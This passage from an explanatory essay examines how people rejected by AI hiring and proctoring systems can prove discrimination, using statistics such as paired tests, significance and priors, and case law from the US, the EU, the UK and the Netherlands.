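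This objection weakens the control that uses white names from poor families, because that control assumes that race and class can be separated. It matters less for the basic finding that the system rejected the file under one name and advanced it under another. That finding is true on any theory of race, and *Bostock*'s instruction to change one thing at a time makes it relevant in an American court. The theory matters when the investigator decides what else to change along with the name. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) tries to account for the criticism by letting an applicant's other features change with the trait, according to a model of how the trait affects them. For Ana, that could mean giving Adam fewer employment gaps. But someone has to estimate how many fewer, and the company will dispute the estimate. It seems best to run the narrow version first, because it needs the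 fewest assumptions, and to report the broader one separately.

### Which part of a legal claim each result supports

| Result | What it helps to prove | What the claimant still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's own file fails, and passes with only the trait changed | The trait was a but-for cause of her rejection | Intent, in the United States |
| Her score rises with the trait changed, but she still fails | The trait played a part, which can be enough under Title VII | Intent; and damages are unlikely |
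| Across many of the deployer's files, one group does worse | The system generally treats that group worse | A link to her own rejection, and intent |
| A published audit finds bias in the same underlying model | Grounds for demanding access to the deployer's system | Evidence about that system |
| Nothing changes | For the deployer, that this signal did not affect these files | A test of proxies and of biased inputs |

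None of the published audits goes further than the fourth row. Gaebler and colleagues had real applicants' files, but they built the rating system themselves, and as far as they know the school district doesn't use one. An and Wang and their colleagues compared group averages, so their comparisons couldn't establish the first row even for a real employer.

In the United Kingdom, the first result helps the claimant more, because it supplies the hypothetical comparator and the claimant doesn't have to prove a discriminatory motive.

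## How large a difference is enough

Suppose the warehouse company's investigator takes the files of 2,000 women who applied over several years and runs two versions of each file through a stored copy of the company's trained model. Version B is the file as the woman submitted it, and version A changes the signals of her sex to a man's. The model passes 600 of the version A files and 560 of the version B files.

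| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 520 | 80 | 600 |
| A fails | 40 | 1,360 | 1,400 |
| Total | 560 | 1,440 | 2,000 |

The 120 discordant pairs show whether the model favors one sex. If it favored neither, each pair would be like a coin toss, and each version would win about 60. The count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of half of √120, or about 5.5. Version A won 80 pairs, 20 more than expected, so the result is 3.65 standard deviations from an even split. (Dividing the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, 40/√120, gives the same result.) Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 3,000 tests.

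The pairing greatly affects the result. If the investigator treated the two versions as separate groups of 2,000 people and compared 30 percent with 28 percent, the difference would be only 1.4 standard deviations, because she would have to allow for the possibility that one group was better qualified.

But the ratio of the two pass rates is 93 percent, well above the four-fifths threshold. The two results are compatible because the ratio measures the size of the difference, while the number of standard deviations measures how unlikely such a difference would be by chance. With 200 files in the same proportions, the ratio would still be 93 percent, but the difference would fall to about 1.2 standard deviations.

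Disparate treatment law sets no minimum ratio, so the 93 percent is no defense to a claim by a woman who lost her place because of her sex. It isn't always a defense to a disparate impact claim either. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3 percent of Black police officers and 0.3 percent of white officers failed a drug test based on hair samples. The Black officers' pass rate was 99 percent of the white officers' rate, but the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, held that a statistically significant difference was enough for a first showing of disparate impact.

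### The 5 percent level and the civil standard

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a system that favors nobody would produce one at least as lopsided by chance less than 5 percent of the time. This calculation starts by assuming that the system does not discriminate. A judge in a civil case has to reason in the other direction, from the result to the probability that the system discriminates, which must be above 50 percent for the plaintiff to win. A result that is significant at the 5 percent level therefore does not mean that discrimination is 95 percent likely.

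Suppose an agency tests 1,000 hiring systems, 100 of which treat women worse. Its test detects 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 900, or 45. Of the 125 flagged systems, 80 (64 percent) discriminate, so a judge who knew only that a system had been flagged should find for the claimant. If only 20 of the 1,000 systems treated women worse, the same test would detect 16 and wrongly flag 49 others. Only about 25 percent of the flagged systems would then discriminate, so a judge with the same information should find for the employer.

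Statisticians call the share of discriminating systems before the test (10 percent in the first case and 2 percent in the second) the prior probability. Converting a significance level into the probability that a judge needs requires a prior probability, and the law doesn't supply one. The closest it comes is an assumption behind the first step of the *McDonnell Douglas* method. In *Furnco*, the Supreme Court presumed that an unexplained rejection of a qualified applicant is more likely than not discriminatory, because people in business rarely act without a reason. How people in business behave is a poor guide to an opaque model, which may reject someone for a pattern in its training data that no person would regard as a reason.

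Strong evidence makes the prior less important. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 systems discriminate, and half of those would give a result as lopsided as 80 to 40. Then ten discriminating systems would give such a result, compared with fewer than one of the other 980 by chance. A judge could start out quite skeptical and still conclude that the warehouse company's model generally favors men.

### Two or three standard deviations

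American courts took their best-known statistical yardstick from a case about grand juries. Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican American convicted of burglary in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that the county had discriminated against Mexican Americans in selecting the grand jury that indicted him. Mexican Americans made up 79.1 percent of the county's population. Of the 870 people the county summoned for grand jury service over 11 years, 339 were Mexican American, whereas a random draw would have included about 688.

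The U.S. Supreme Court did the arithmetic in a footnote to *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). The standard deviation was √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court remarked that, in large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. It held that Partida had made a first showing of intentional discrimination. He won because the state offered almost no evidence in reply and did not call the commissioners who had picked the names.

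The Court did not need to choose between two and three standard deviations, because 29 is far beyond both. The choice matters in closer cases, because chance produces a gap of more than two standard deviations about once in 22 tries and more than three about once in 370.

Later that year, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) brought the calculation into employment law. A school district outside St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. The government compared this with all teachers in the city and the surrounding county, of whom 15.4 percent were Black. At that rate, the expected number of Black hires was about 62, and the gap was more than six standard deviations. The district wanted to leave out the city, which had tried to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black. Without the city, the Black share of teachers was 5.7 percent,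 the expected number was 23, and the gap was less than two standard deviations.

The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to choose the right comparison. It said that gross disparities alone can sometimes establish a first showing that an employer regularly discriminates, but that statistical proof doesn't require precise calculations of significance. In dissent, Justice Stevens noted that, according to one of his law clerks, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 23 and 15 only about 5 percent of the time. The clerk and the majority were describing the same gap, which is borderline because it looks significant if one counts only shortfalls of Black teachers but not if one also counts equally large surpluses.

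A paired-input test avoids the dispute that decided *Hazelwood*, over which people were available and qualified, because the investigator compares two versions of the same file. The two sides may still disagree about which files she should have tested.

In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service relied on a regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. It showed that in 1975 they earned $395 a year less than white colleagues with the same education, length of service and job title. The appeals court rejected the regression because it left out other factors that affect pay, such as differences between counties. The Supreme Court disagreed because leaving out a factor normally affects only the weight of the evidence. It added that a claimant need not prove discrimination with "scientific certainty".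 An employer that objects to a missing factor therefore has a stronger objection if it shows that including the factor would change the result. The same applies to a company that objects to an imperfect paired test when it has the system and could run a better one.

### How much a few replies can prove

An investigator without a copy of a system may be able to send it only a few test applications. In *Reasonable Doubt*, the economists Kline and Walters (2020) worked out how much an investigator can learn about one employer from so few replies. They reanalyzed three earlier experiments with fictitious résumés. In the largest, researchers had sent four résumés in response to each of 2,305 American job advertisements and varied how many of the four had distinctively Black names.

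Kline and Walters assume that each job has one probability of calling back a white applicant and another of calling back a Black applicant, and they count the job as discriminating if the two differ. They first use the replies from all the jobs to estimate how these probabilities vary. If no employer discriminated, then among those that received two résumés from each group and called back exactly two applicants, one in six would call back both white applicants by chance. Any excess over one in six is evidence that some employers discriminate. Kline and Walters then use the estimates from all the jobs as the prior and combine them with the replies from a single job.

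For a job where the employer called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant, the estimated probability of discrimination is at least 85 percent. With a simpler model, in which 17 percent of employers discriminate heavily and the rest not at all, the figure is 62 percent. The second estimate is below the first one's minimum, so neither should be taken as exact. But both are above 50 percent, even though the same four replies would not be statistically significant on an ordinary test, because chance alone would produce them one time in six. A judge who insisted on significance would be requiring more proof than the civil standard does.

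A strict significance level can also be too lenient. With four applications per job, a regulator who accepted a 1 percent risk of investigating each innocent employer would investigate some employers with only a 33 percent probability of discriminating. Most of the investigations would target innocent employers, because they far outnumber those that discriminate.

Sending ten applications to each job works better. If the regulator investigated only employers with at least an 80 percent probability of discriminating, it would catch about 7.5 percent of those that discriminate and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 employers, it would catch about 13 of the 170 that discriminate and wrongly investigate one or two.

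The method is harder to apply to AI decision systems. The prior has to come from a large group of similar employers or systems, and nobody has tested thousands of deployed hiring systems in the same way. A court might also hesitate to treat other companies' behavior as evidence against the defendant. An investigator with access to the system has little need for that indirect evidence, because she can run thousands of files instead of sending ten. Kline and Walters also take a regulator's point of view. They estimate whether an employer tends to treat applicants differently, but not whether it did so to a particular person.

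### From the pattern to one applicant

The Supreme Court treated that gap as decisive in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Georgia had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. He relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases in the state. After adjusting for 39 other factors, the study found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for defendants charged with killing white victims as for those charged with killing Black victims. The Court assumed that the study was sound but ruled against him, five to four, because he had not proved that the people who decided his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose.

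The Court distinguished employment cases, where it accepts statistics as proof of intent, partly because they involve fewer decision-makers and the employer can explain what it did. A single hiring model is easier to judge in this respect than hundreds of Georgia juries. But a rejected applicant still has to connect the statistical pattern to her own rejection. As *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) puts it, to name a defendant, the law has to "identify a concrete decision" that discrimination affected.

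The warehouse company's totals are weak evidence of that connection. The model rejected 1,440 women, 80 of whom would have passed if they had been men. If a court knows only that Ana is one of the 1,440, the probability that her sex was a but-for cause of her rejection is 80/1,440, or 5.6 percent.

If the company disclosed only the two pass totals, the court would know even less. At least 40 of the rejected women would have passed as men, because version A passes 40 more files than version B. At most 600 would have, because version A passes only 600 files. The probability that a woman picked at random from the 1,440 rejected would have passed as a man is therefore between 3 and 42 percent, which is too low even at the upper end.

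Ana would have a stronger case if she knew her score. Suppose that 100 of the rejected women scored within five points of the cutoff, and that 70 of the 80 women who would have passed as men were among them. If Ana was one of those 100, the probability that she would have passed as a man rises to 70 percent. A claimant who can't get a copy of the model should therefore ask for the test results broken down by score.

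Rerunning Ana's own file is better still, because it shows whether she is one of the 80 or one of the other 1,360. If a stored model always gives the same file the same result, one pair is enough and she doesn't need a significance test. The test of 2,000 files helps predict how the model will treat other applicants, but it can't make the result for her file more certain.

In a pattern-or-practice case like *Teamsters*, the pattern can still create a presumption that each rejected woman was a victim of discrimination. The company could answer by rerunning the women's files as men's, which would show that 1,360 of the women would still have failed. But some of those women may have lost points because of their sex, and they could argue under Title VII that sex was a motivating factor. A table of passes and failures doesn't show lost points, so the investigator should keep the scores as well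 as the decisions.

### When the same file can pass or fail

Kim and Eisler point out that a language model's individual answers may vary while its overall pattern stays stable and testable. A regulator can therefore test how a system treats women in general, but a woman whom the system rejected once will find it harder to prove that her own rejection was discriminatory.

Suppose a language model passes a woman's file 55 percent of the time when the file presents her as a man and 45 percent of the time when it presents her as a woman. The deployer ran the model once, with the file presenting her as a woman, and the model rejected her. Given that rejection, the probability that she would have passed as a man could be anything from 18 to 100 percent.

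To see why, suppose that each run begins with a draw from 100 tickets, and that the ticket determines the result for either version. Version A passes on 55 tickets, and version B fails on 55. Those add up to 110, but there are only 100 tickets, so A passes and B fails on at least 10 of them, and at most 55. She was rejected, so the ticket drawn in her case was one of the 55 on which B fails. The probability that A would have passed on the same ticket is therefore between 10/55 (18 percent) and 55/55 (100 percent).

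| How the two versions are linked | A passes on | B passes on | Chance that A would have passed, given that B failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky tickets are lucky for both | Tickets 1–55 | Tickets 1–45 | 10/55 = 18% |
| Each version draws its own ticket | Any 55 | Any 45 | 55% |
| Tickets that are lucky for one are unlucky for the other | Tickets 1–55 | Tickets 56–100 | 55/55 = 100% |

Running the file another 10,000 times would measure the 55 and 45 percent more precisely. It wouldn't narrow this range if each run makes a fresh draw, because separate runs don't show what the other version would have done with the same draw.

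Some systems let the user set a seed, a number that determines the random draws. If the deployer recorded the seed of the original decision, and the rest of the system is unchanged, the investigator can replay that decision with only the applicant's sex changed. This is the closest match to the "one thing at a time" test in *Bostock*. But deployers often don't record seeds. Even with the same seed, a different name changes the text the model processes, so the same random numbers can lead to quite different wording, and it isn't obvious that reusing the seed holds the effect of chance constant.

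Without a replay, a cautious court could look only at the low end of the range. The low end exceeds 50 percent when the model rejects the file more than twice as often in version B as in version A. American courts have used a similar rule in some toxic chemical cases, asking whether exposure more than doubled a person's risk of a disease. Here the rejection rates are 55 and 45 percent, so the higher rate is far less than double the lower one.

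Ana's earlier test comes closer. A language model advanced her file in 14 of 40 runs as Ana and 26 of 40 as Adam, a difference of about 2.7 standard deviations, which is significant at the 5 percent level. The model rejected her in 65 percent of the runs as Ana and 35 percent as Adam, so the probability that her name was a but-for cause of her rejection is between 46 and 100 percent. The test is therefore good evidence that her name affects her chances, but it doesn't establish that her name was more likely than not a but-for cause of the actual decision.

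A claimant in this position has a better argument under the motivating-factor rule, because being a woman lowered her chance of passing whichever ticket the system drew. A court could also compensate her for the lost chance itself. Judge Richard Posner suggested this approach for competitive promotions in *Doll v. Brown* (1996), but it is not the usual rule in discrimination cases. The approach would suit random systems well, because an investigator can measure the lost chance even when nobody can say what would have happened in a particular run.

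### Very large tests and many comparisons

An investigator can easily rerun the software on enough files to make a tiny difference statistically significant. Suppose she runs a million pairs, and 5,300 discordant pairs favor men while 4,700 favor women. The difference is six standard deviations, but the pass rates differ by only 0.06 percentage points. For most purposes, reporting the size of the difference and the uncertainty around it is more useful than reporting its significance. In the test of 2,000 files, men's advantage was 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.1.

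A small net difference can also hide many individual reversals, as with the 10,000 in the test of a million pairs. Some may be reactions to a particular name, which the control with a second woman's name would reveal. But discrimination against women in some decisions can also offset discrimination against men in others. Using data from an experiment in Mexico City, Kline and Walters estimate that employers discriminated against women in at least 9 percent of jobs and against men in at least 19 percent, while the average gap in callbacks was only about 3 percentage points.

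The more comparisons an investigator makes, the more likely she is to find a significant difference by chance. Suppose she tests four traits in each of five jobs, which makes 20 comparisons. If the system ignores all four traits and the tests are independent, there is still a 64 percent chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5 percent level. If she reports only the significant result, she will mislead the court.

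The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, so that each of the 20 must be significant at 0.25 percent, or about three standard deviations. The result of 3.65 for the warehouse company's model would pass. With hundreds of comparisons, this correction becomes so strict that it misses real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and loosens the threshold at each successive rank, so that on average no more than 5 percent of the reported findings are false alarms.

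Courts have a rougher safeguard, which is *Castaneda*'s requirement of proof "over a significant period of time". The Fourth Circuit cited it in *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982) against a prisoner who was challenging his grand jury and wanted the court to concentrate on the figures for 1977. His choice wasn't arbitrary, since 1977 was the year of his indictment and the only one in which the same three commissioners had served together. The case shows why an investigator should write down which comparisons she will make, and why, before she sees any results. A woman who applied for one job can reasonably test that job alone, but a lawyer who searches hundreds of jobs for the worst result has to correct for the number she searched.

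### Differences that disappear in the total

Too few comparisons can be just as misleading. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by a single vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model for each position either recommended them or did not. Employers typically rejected people without a recommendation.

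Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio is 90 percent, so the vendor passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then examined each position separately and counted an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 80 percent and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6 percent) met both conditions, and 10.6 percent still did after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For Hispanic applicants, the correction reduced the share from 6.1 to 0.8 percent, so most of those apparent disparities could have been due to chance.

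About 26 percent of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the models had an adverse impact on them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most favored group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have succeeded.

Sarah Bana explained the pattern in HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* with the example of a model that favors one group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job. The model recommends 80 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse, and 30 Black and 60 white applicants for finance. Each group receives 110 recommendations, so the overall rates are equal, but Black applicants for finance jobs are recommended at half the white rate.

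Totals can also hide differences between the stages of a selection process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency and found that women made up 51.5 percent of people registered and 49.8 percent of those hired, not a significant difference. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, the ratio of shortlisting rates was 0.786, just below four-fifths, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 tries.

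The Stanford study measured impact, so it can't show that a model would have recommended the same applicant if that person had been white. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and about 60 percent of applicants had not reported their race. A paired-input test would also be difficult, because a record of how someone played a game contains no name to change. An investigator could use the tests for proxies to look for features of play that stand in for race. The best place to start is the 82 positions that remained after the correction, where unequal treatment is most likely to be found if there is any.

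The study also shows that rerunning decisions is practical on a large scale. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models and got usable results for 939 of them. All 939 would have been recommended by at least 52 models, including people whom the system had turned down for every job they had applied for. A vendor that can do this for a research project will struggle to persuade a court that rerunning one claimant's file is too burdensome.

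## When the deployer must explain the decision

An American court can order a vendor to rerun Ana's file, but normally only after her complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. When she writes that complaint, she may have only a rejection email. A European applicant often starts with as little evidence, but European courts can count an employer's secrecy against the employer. Once the applicant has shown enough, a European employer must prove that it did not discriminate, whereas an American employer only has to produce evidence of another reason for the rejection.

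### What an American complaint must contain

The Supreme Court set a lenient standard for discrimination complaints in *Swierkiewicz v. Sorema* (2002). Akos Swierkiewicz, a 53-year-old Hungarian, was chief underwriter at a reinsurance company with a French parent. The company's French chief executive gave most of his work to a 32-year-old Frenchman and eventually fired Swierkiewicz. The lower courts dismissed his claims because he had not alleged every element of the *McDonnell Douglas* first showing. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because the first showing is a standard for evidence and a claimant who later finds direct proof may never need it. His complaint was sufficient because it described the events and included dates and the ages and nationalities of some of the people involved.

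Two later cases raised the pleading standard for all civil complaints. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), an antitrust case, the Court required a complaint to allege enough facts to make its claim plausible, not merely conceivable. The Court applied this test to a discrimination claim in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim detained after the September 11 attacks, alleged that the attorney general and the FBI director had approved harsh detention conditions because of detainees' race, religion or national origin. By five votes to four, the Court disregarded this allegation as a bare conclusion. It thought the remaining facts were more likely explained by officials' desire to hold terrorism suspects securely until the suspects were cleared. It added that a complaint like his does not entitle the plaintiff to discovery.

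The Court has never overruled *Swierkiewicz*, so lower courts have to apply all three cases, and they disagree about how. In *Swanson v. Citibank* (2010), a Black homeowner alleged that the bank had refused her a loan because of her race. The bank's appraiser had valued her house at $170,000, and her own appraiser later valued it at $240,000. Two Seventh Circuit judges let her claim proceed because she had identified the kind of discrimination, who was responsible and when it happened. Judge Posner dissented because he thought the low appraisal was more likely due to carelessness than racism.

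His objection is a serious problem for anyone rejected by software, because most rejections have an innocent explanation. Swierkiewicz knew who had replaced him and what his boss was like, but Ana doesn't know who got the interviews or what the system measured. Courts do let claimants plead "on information and belief" when the other side holds the facts, but she still has to say what her belief rests on. She could cite her qualifications, a rejection that came too fast for a person to have read her file, a published audit of the same product, or, most helpfully, a second application that succeeded under a man's name. She also needs some fact that points to intent. Derek Mobley lost his treatment claim against Workday because he lacked one.

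### Access through discovery

If her complaint survives, Ana can demand anything relevant to her claim, provided the demand is proportionate. Under the federal rules, judges deciding what is proportionate must consider the parties' relative access to information, which favors an applicant facing an opaque system. She can also inspect and test electronically stored information, so she can ask for a working copy of the model as well as documents. If the vendor holds the model, she can subpoena the vendor. Either company may object that the model is a trade secret, but judges usually respond by allowing only lawyers and experts to see it.

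She can also require the warehouse company to name a witness to testify on its behalf about how the system scored her. The company must prepare that witness with the information reasonably available to it, so "nobody here knows" is an acceptable answer only if the company has tried to find out.

The larger danger is that the evidence will be lost first. Federal rules require employers to keep hiring records for a year, and longer once someone has filed a charge with the EEOC, but it is unclear whether "records" includes a model version that a vendor hosts and retrains. So Ana's lawyer should write to both companies at once, asking them to preserve the model version, the prompt, the cutoff, her file as the system received it, and any random seed. If a party that should have kept electronic evidence loses it, a judge can order measures to cure the harm, but can tell the jury to presume that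 the evidence was unfavorable only if the party destroyed it to keep it from Ana.

### Whether a low ranking is a reason

Suppose Ana makes her first showing, and the company answers that its system ranked her 412th and it interviewed the top 300. *Burdine* requires a reason that is "clear and reasonably specific". A rank is clear, but it is harder to say whether it is specific enough, and no appeals court seems to have decided that for an AI decision system.

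The company can reasonably argue that a score is a sufficient explanation, because it only has to produce evidence, not persuade. Employers have long defended decisions by pointing to a test score or an interview panel's marks, and courts routinely accept that the successful candidate scored higher. The law doesn't require a good reason, so an employer may use a silly test if it gives everyone the same one. A score is also easier to check than a manager's impression that three employees didn't get along.

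But under *Burdine*, the reason must give the claimant "a full and fair opportunity to demonstrate pretext", and if the reason is a bare rank, she can dispute only the arithmetic. The closest precedent is *Figueroa v. Pompeo* (2019). Selection boards at the State Department had repeatedly ranked a Hispanic diplomat too low for promotion, and the department said only that the boards had applied its published criteria and found others better. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that this did not meet even the light burden of production, because the department had to explain how the boards had applied the criteria to him. The Eleventh Circuit had drawn a similar line in *Chapman v. AI Transport* (2000), a case about a trucking company. The court thought that "I did not like his appearance" might not be enough to explain rejecting an applicant, but that it would be enough if the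 employer added that his hair was uncombed and he had dandruff on his shoulders.

Credit law is stricter still. Regulation B entitles a rejected borrower to the principal reasons for the decision, and telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. This rule covers notices to borrowers, not evidence in court, but it shows that lenders can extract reasons from a scoring system when they have to.

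The arguments against accepting a bare rank seem stronger, as Ana's case illustrates. The system gave her 57 points. If the company had to itemize them, it might report 40 for experience, 22 for a skills test and none for a forklift license. Those add up to 62, and the five-point difference is the deduction for being a woman. The company would then have to disclose the deduction or lie about it, which it could avoid by reporting only the total.

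With a trained model, the itemization is less dependable. Software can divide a score among the entries in a file, but different methods divide it differently when the entries are related, and a penalty for being a woman may appear as a penalty for part-time work. Even so, the itemization would give Ana something to test. An employer that can't itemize at all might give her a working copy of the model and argue that this gives her a better opportunity than any explanation would. A court could reasonably accept the copy as a substitute, though it is not strictly a reason. With a language model, the problem is that the explanation it prints may be specific enough to satisfy the burden of production without being the real reason.

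### When a European employer has to prove its case

The European rule arose from a case about an opaque pay system. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in a wage group the same basic rate and added individual supplements for mobility, training and seniority. According to a Czech government summary, Úřad vlády ČR's *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, a woman could not find out why she earned less than a man doing the same work. Her union could show only that men earned 6.85 percent more on average than women in the same wage groups.

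In 1989 the EU's Court of Justice held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency", and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The court reasoned, in a passage that Dawson quotes, that women would otherwise lose "any effective means of enforcing" equal pay.

An average is weak evidence by itself, because the men may have been better trained. The court accepted it because Danfoss's secrecy had kept the women from obtaining better evidence, which the company was free to present. The same reasoning fits an opaque scoring model quite well. But the Danfoss employees had a union that could collect pay figures, while rejected applicants usually don't know how others scored.

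Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, applied twice to a German company, Speech Design, for a job as an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation, although it didn't dispute that she had the expertise it had advertised for. She asked to see the successful applicant's file. In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU discrimination law gave her no right to see it. But the court added that an employer's complete refusal to provide information may count among the facts that support a presumption of discrimination. The German courts still had to weigh those facts, and in 2013 the Federal Labour Court ruled against her.

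Under *Meister*, therefore, an employer's secrecy can count against it but does not decide the case. Some scholars doubt that this is enough for applicants screened by a learning system. Carter (2024), in *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates*, argues that these applicants can't make even an initial showing of direct discrimination, because machine learning prevents them from demonstrating the cause. Parviainen is more optimistic. She reads the directives as letting a court infer unequal treatment from what the system does, without an explanation of how it works internally. On her reading, ranking women's CVs below comparable CVs from men can itself be unequal treatment. For the most opaque systems, she would require the employer to answer once an applicant shows that she met the advertised criteria, that she has a protected trait, that the employer rejected her, and that a similar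 application without signs of the trait did better.

Parviainen also proposes that an employer's failure to give applicants the information that data protection law requires could be enough to shift the burden of proof. She drew some support from a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which would have presumed fault when a company disobeyed an order to disclose evidence. The European Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025, which weakens this part of her argument, but the four-part test does not depend on the directive. She also worries that a language model's varying answers make such tests unreliable. This seems too pessimistic, because repeated runs can measure the variation.

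### What a British claimant must still prove

Section 136 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 works in two stages. The tribunal first considers evidence from both sides, ignoring the employer's explanation, and decides whether the facts could support a finding of discrimination. If they could, it must find discrimination unless the employer proves that the protected trait played no part in its reasons.

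The UK Supreme Court case *Royal Mail Group Ltd (Respondent) v Efobi (Appellant)* (2021) concerned a postman born in Nigeria, with qualifications in computing, who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 managerial or technical jobs at Royal Mail. Royal Mail called none of the people who had rejected him as witnesses and relied on two managers who knew how its recruitment worked in general. Mr Efobi argued that section 136 had relieved claimants of any burden of proof at the first stage because it refers to "facts" without saying who must prove them.

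The justices unanimously disagreed. A claimant still has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination. Efobi wanted the tribunal to infer from the missing witnesses that the recruiters knew his race and that the successful candidates were of a different race. The court held that the tribunal was free not to draw those inferences, and that the two facts would not have been enough to support an inference of discrimination anyway. *Efobi v Royal Mail Group*, a commentary on the ruling, argues that the court never properly addressed what evidence should count towards a first showing, and that the result might have been different if it had.

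An applicant to a British warehouse company would therefore lose if she proved only that she is a woman, was qualified, and was passed over for a man. A paired-input test in which her file passes under a man's name would supply the evidence Efobi lacked. If the tribunal accepted that evidence, the company would have to prove that her sex played no part in the rejection. Suppose the vendor has since deleted the model that rejected her, and the expert evidence on whether that version penalized women is evenly balanced. An American court would find for the company, but the British tribunal would find for her because the company had not met its burden of proof.

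A deployer that says "the vendor's system gave her a low score, and we don't know why" might just satisfy an American judge at the second step, but should lose in Britain once the burden has shifted.

### Robin Pocornie's exams

The Netherlands has applied this two-stage method to software. During the pandemic, the university VU Amsterdam used a program called Proctorio to prevent cheating in exams that students took at home. The program used the webcam to check for a face before showing the questions. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student, repeatedly saw messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". She sometimes lost access during an exam and had to log in again. The software worked when she shone a lamp directly at her face.

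After the university rejected her complaint, she took it to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The institute investigates discrimination complaints, but its decisions are not binding and it can't impose fines or award damages (Cursor, *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*).

In December 2022, the institute gave an interim ruling that she had shown enough for a presumption of discrimination. She was the first to do so in a case about an algorithm there, according to the institute's press release, PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). The presumption rested on both sides' agreement that the software had inconvenienced her on several occasions, and on academic research showing that face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin.

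The research concerned other programs and other people, so it could not show what had happened to Pocornie. The institute accepted it because she had no effective way to examine Proctorio herself, and EU case law allows someone in that position to rely on more general data. Much the same reasoning had let the Danfoss employees rely on averages. The research alone would have described only a risk to Black students in general, but it counted in Pocornie's case because she had also had the kind of trouble it predicted.

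The university had already cited an external investigation in reply. According to Proctorio, the investigation had found nothing wrong, but the report was not public and the institute could not check it. The university also said its own log data showed that the student had not had exceptional trouble. The institute found these data incomplete, partly because they did not sufficiently compare her with other students. It gave the university ten weeks to provide better evidence.

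In its final ruling, on October 17, 2023, the institute sided with the university on the software. The university's analysis of login data now satisfied the institute that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students taking the same exams. She had taken longer to get through the checks in one exam and had to restart, but the institute attributed this to causes unrelated to her skin color, "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023). The institute added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations.

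The university lost on its handling of her complaint, which it had left untouched for seven months. The institute found that this delay was itself racial discrimination, according to Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. VU Amsterdam's apology, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), described this finding only as a lack of sufficient care. Dutch equal treatment law requires organizations to take discrimination complaints seriously, even if they turn out to be unjustified. The institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's assurances.

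### What the login data could show

Pocornie's supporters were unhappy with the ruling, and so was the human rights lawyer Nani Jansen Reventlow. In *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies* (2023), she criticizes the institute for preferring "neutral" explanations to Pocornie's own account and for excusing a university that had mostly relied on the vendor's assurances. The second criticism is fair about how the university bought the software, but it is a weaker objection to the ruling on the software itself, because that ruling relied on the university's logs.

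Those logs may also reflect a workaround, because Pocornie took exams with a lamp shining in her face, and the lamp helped. If the logs cover those exams, the university compared her results with the lamp to those of students who didn't need one. She could then have had a similar number of restarts even if the software detected her face less easily. A count of login problems doesn't answer the point Pocornie made after the ruling, reported in DutchNews.nl's *Cheating algorithm did not discriminate against black student* (2023), that she had needed the light and her white classmates had not.

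Lighting is also an ambiguous explanation. Proctorio concedes in its *Response to RTL Nieuws* that face detection depends on lighting. But if darker skin needs more light, a dim room could be bright enough for a white student and too dark for a Black one. The lighting would then be how the unequal treatment happens, not an alternative explanation for it. Glasses and a bad connection are better explanations because they affect students of every color, but someone would still have to show that they caused her particular error messages, and a lost connection doesn't obviously produce "face not found".

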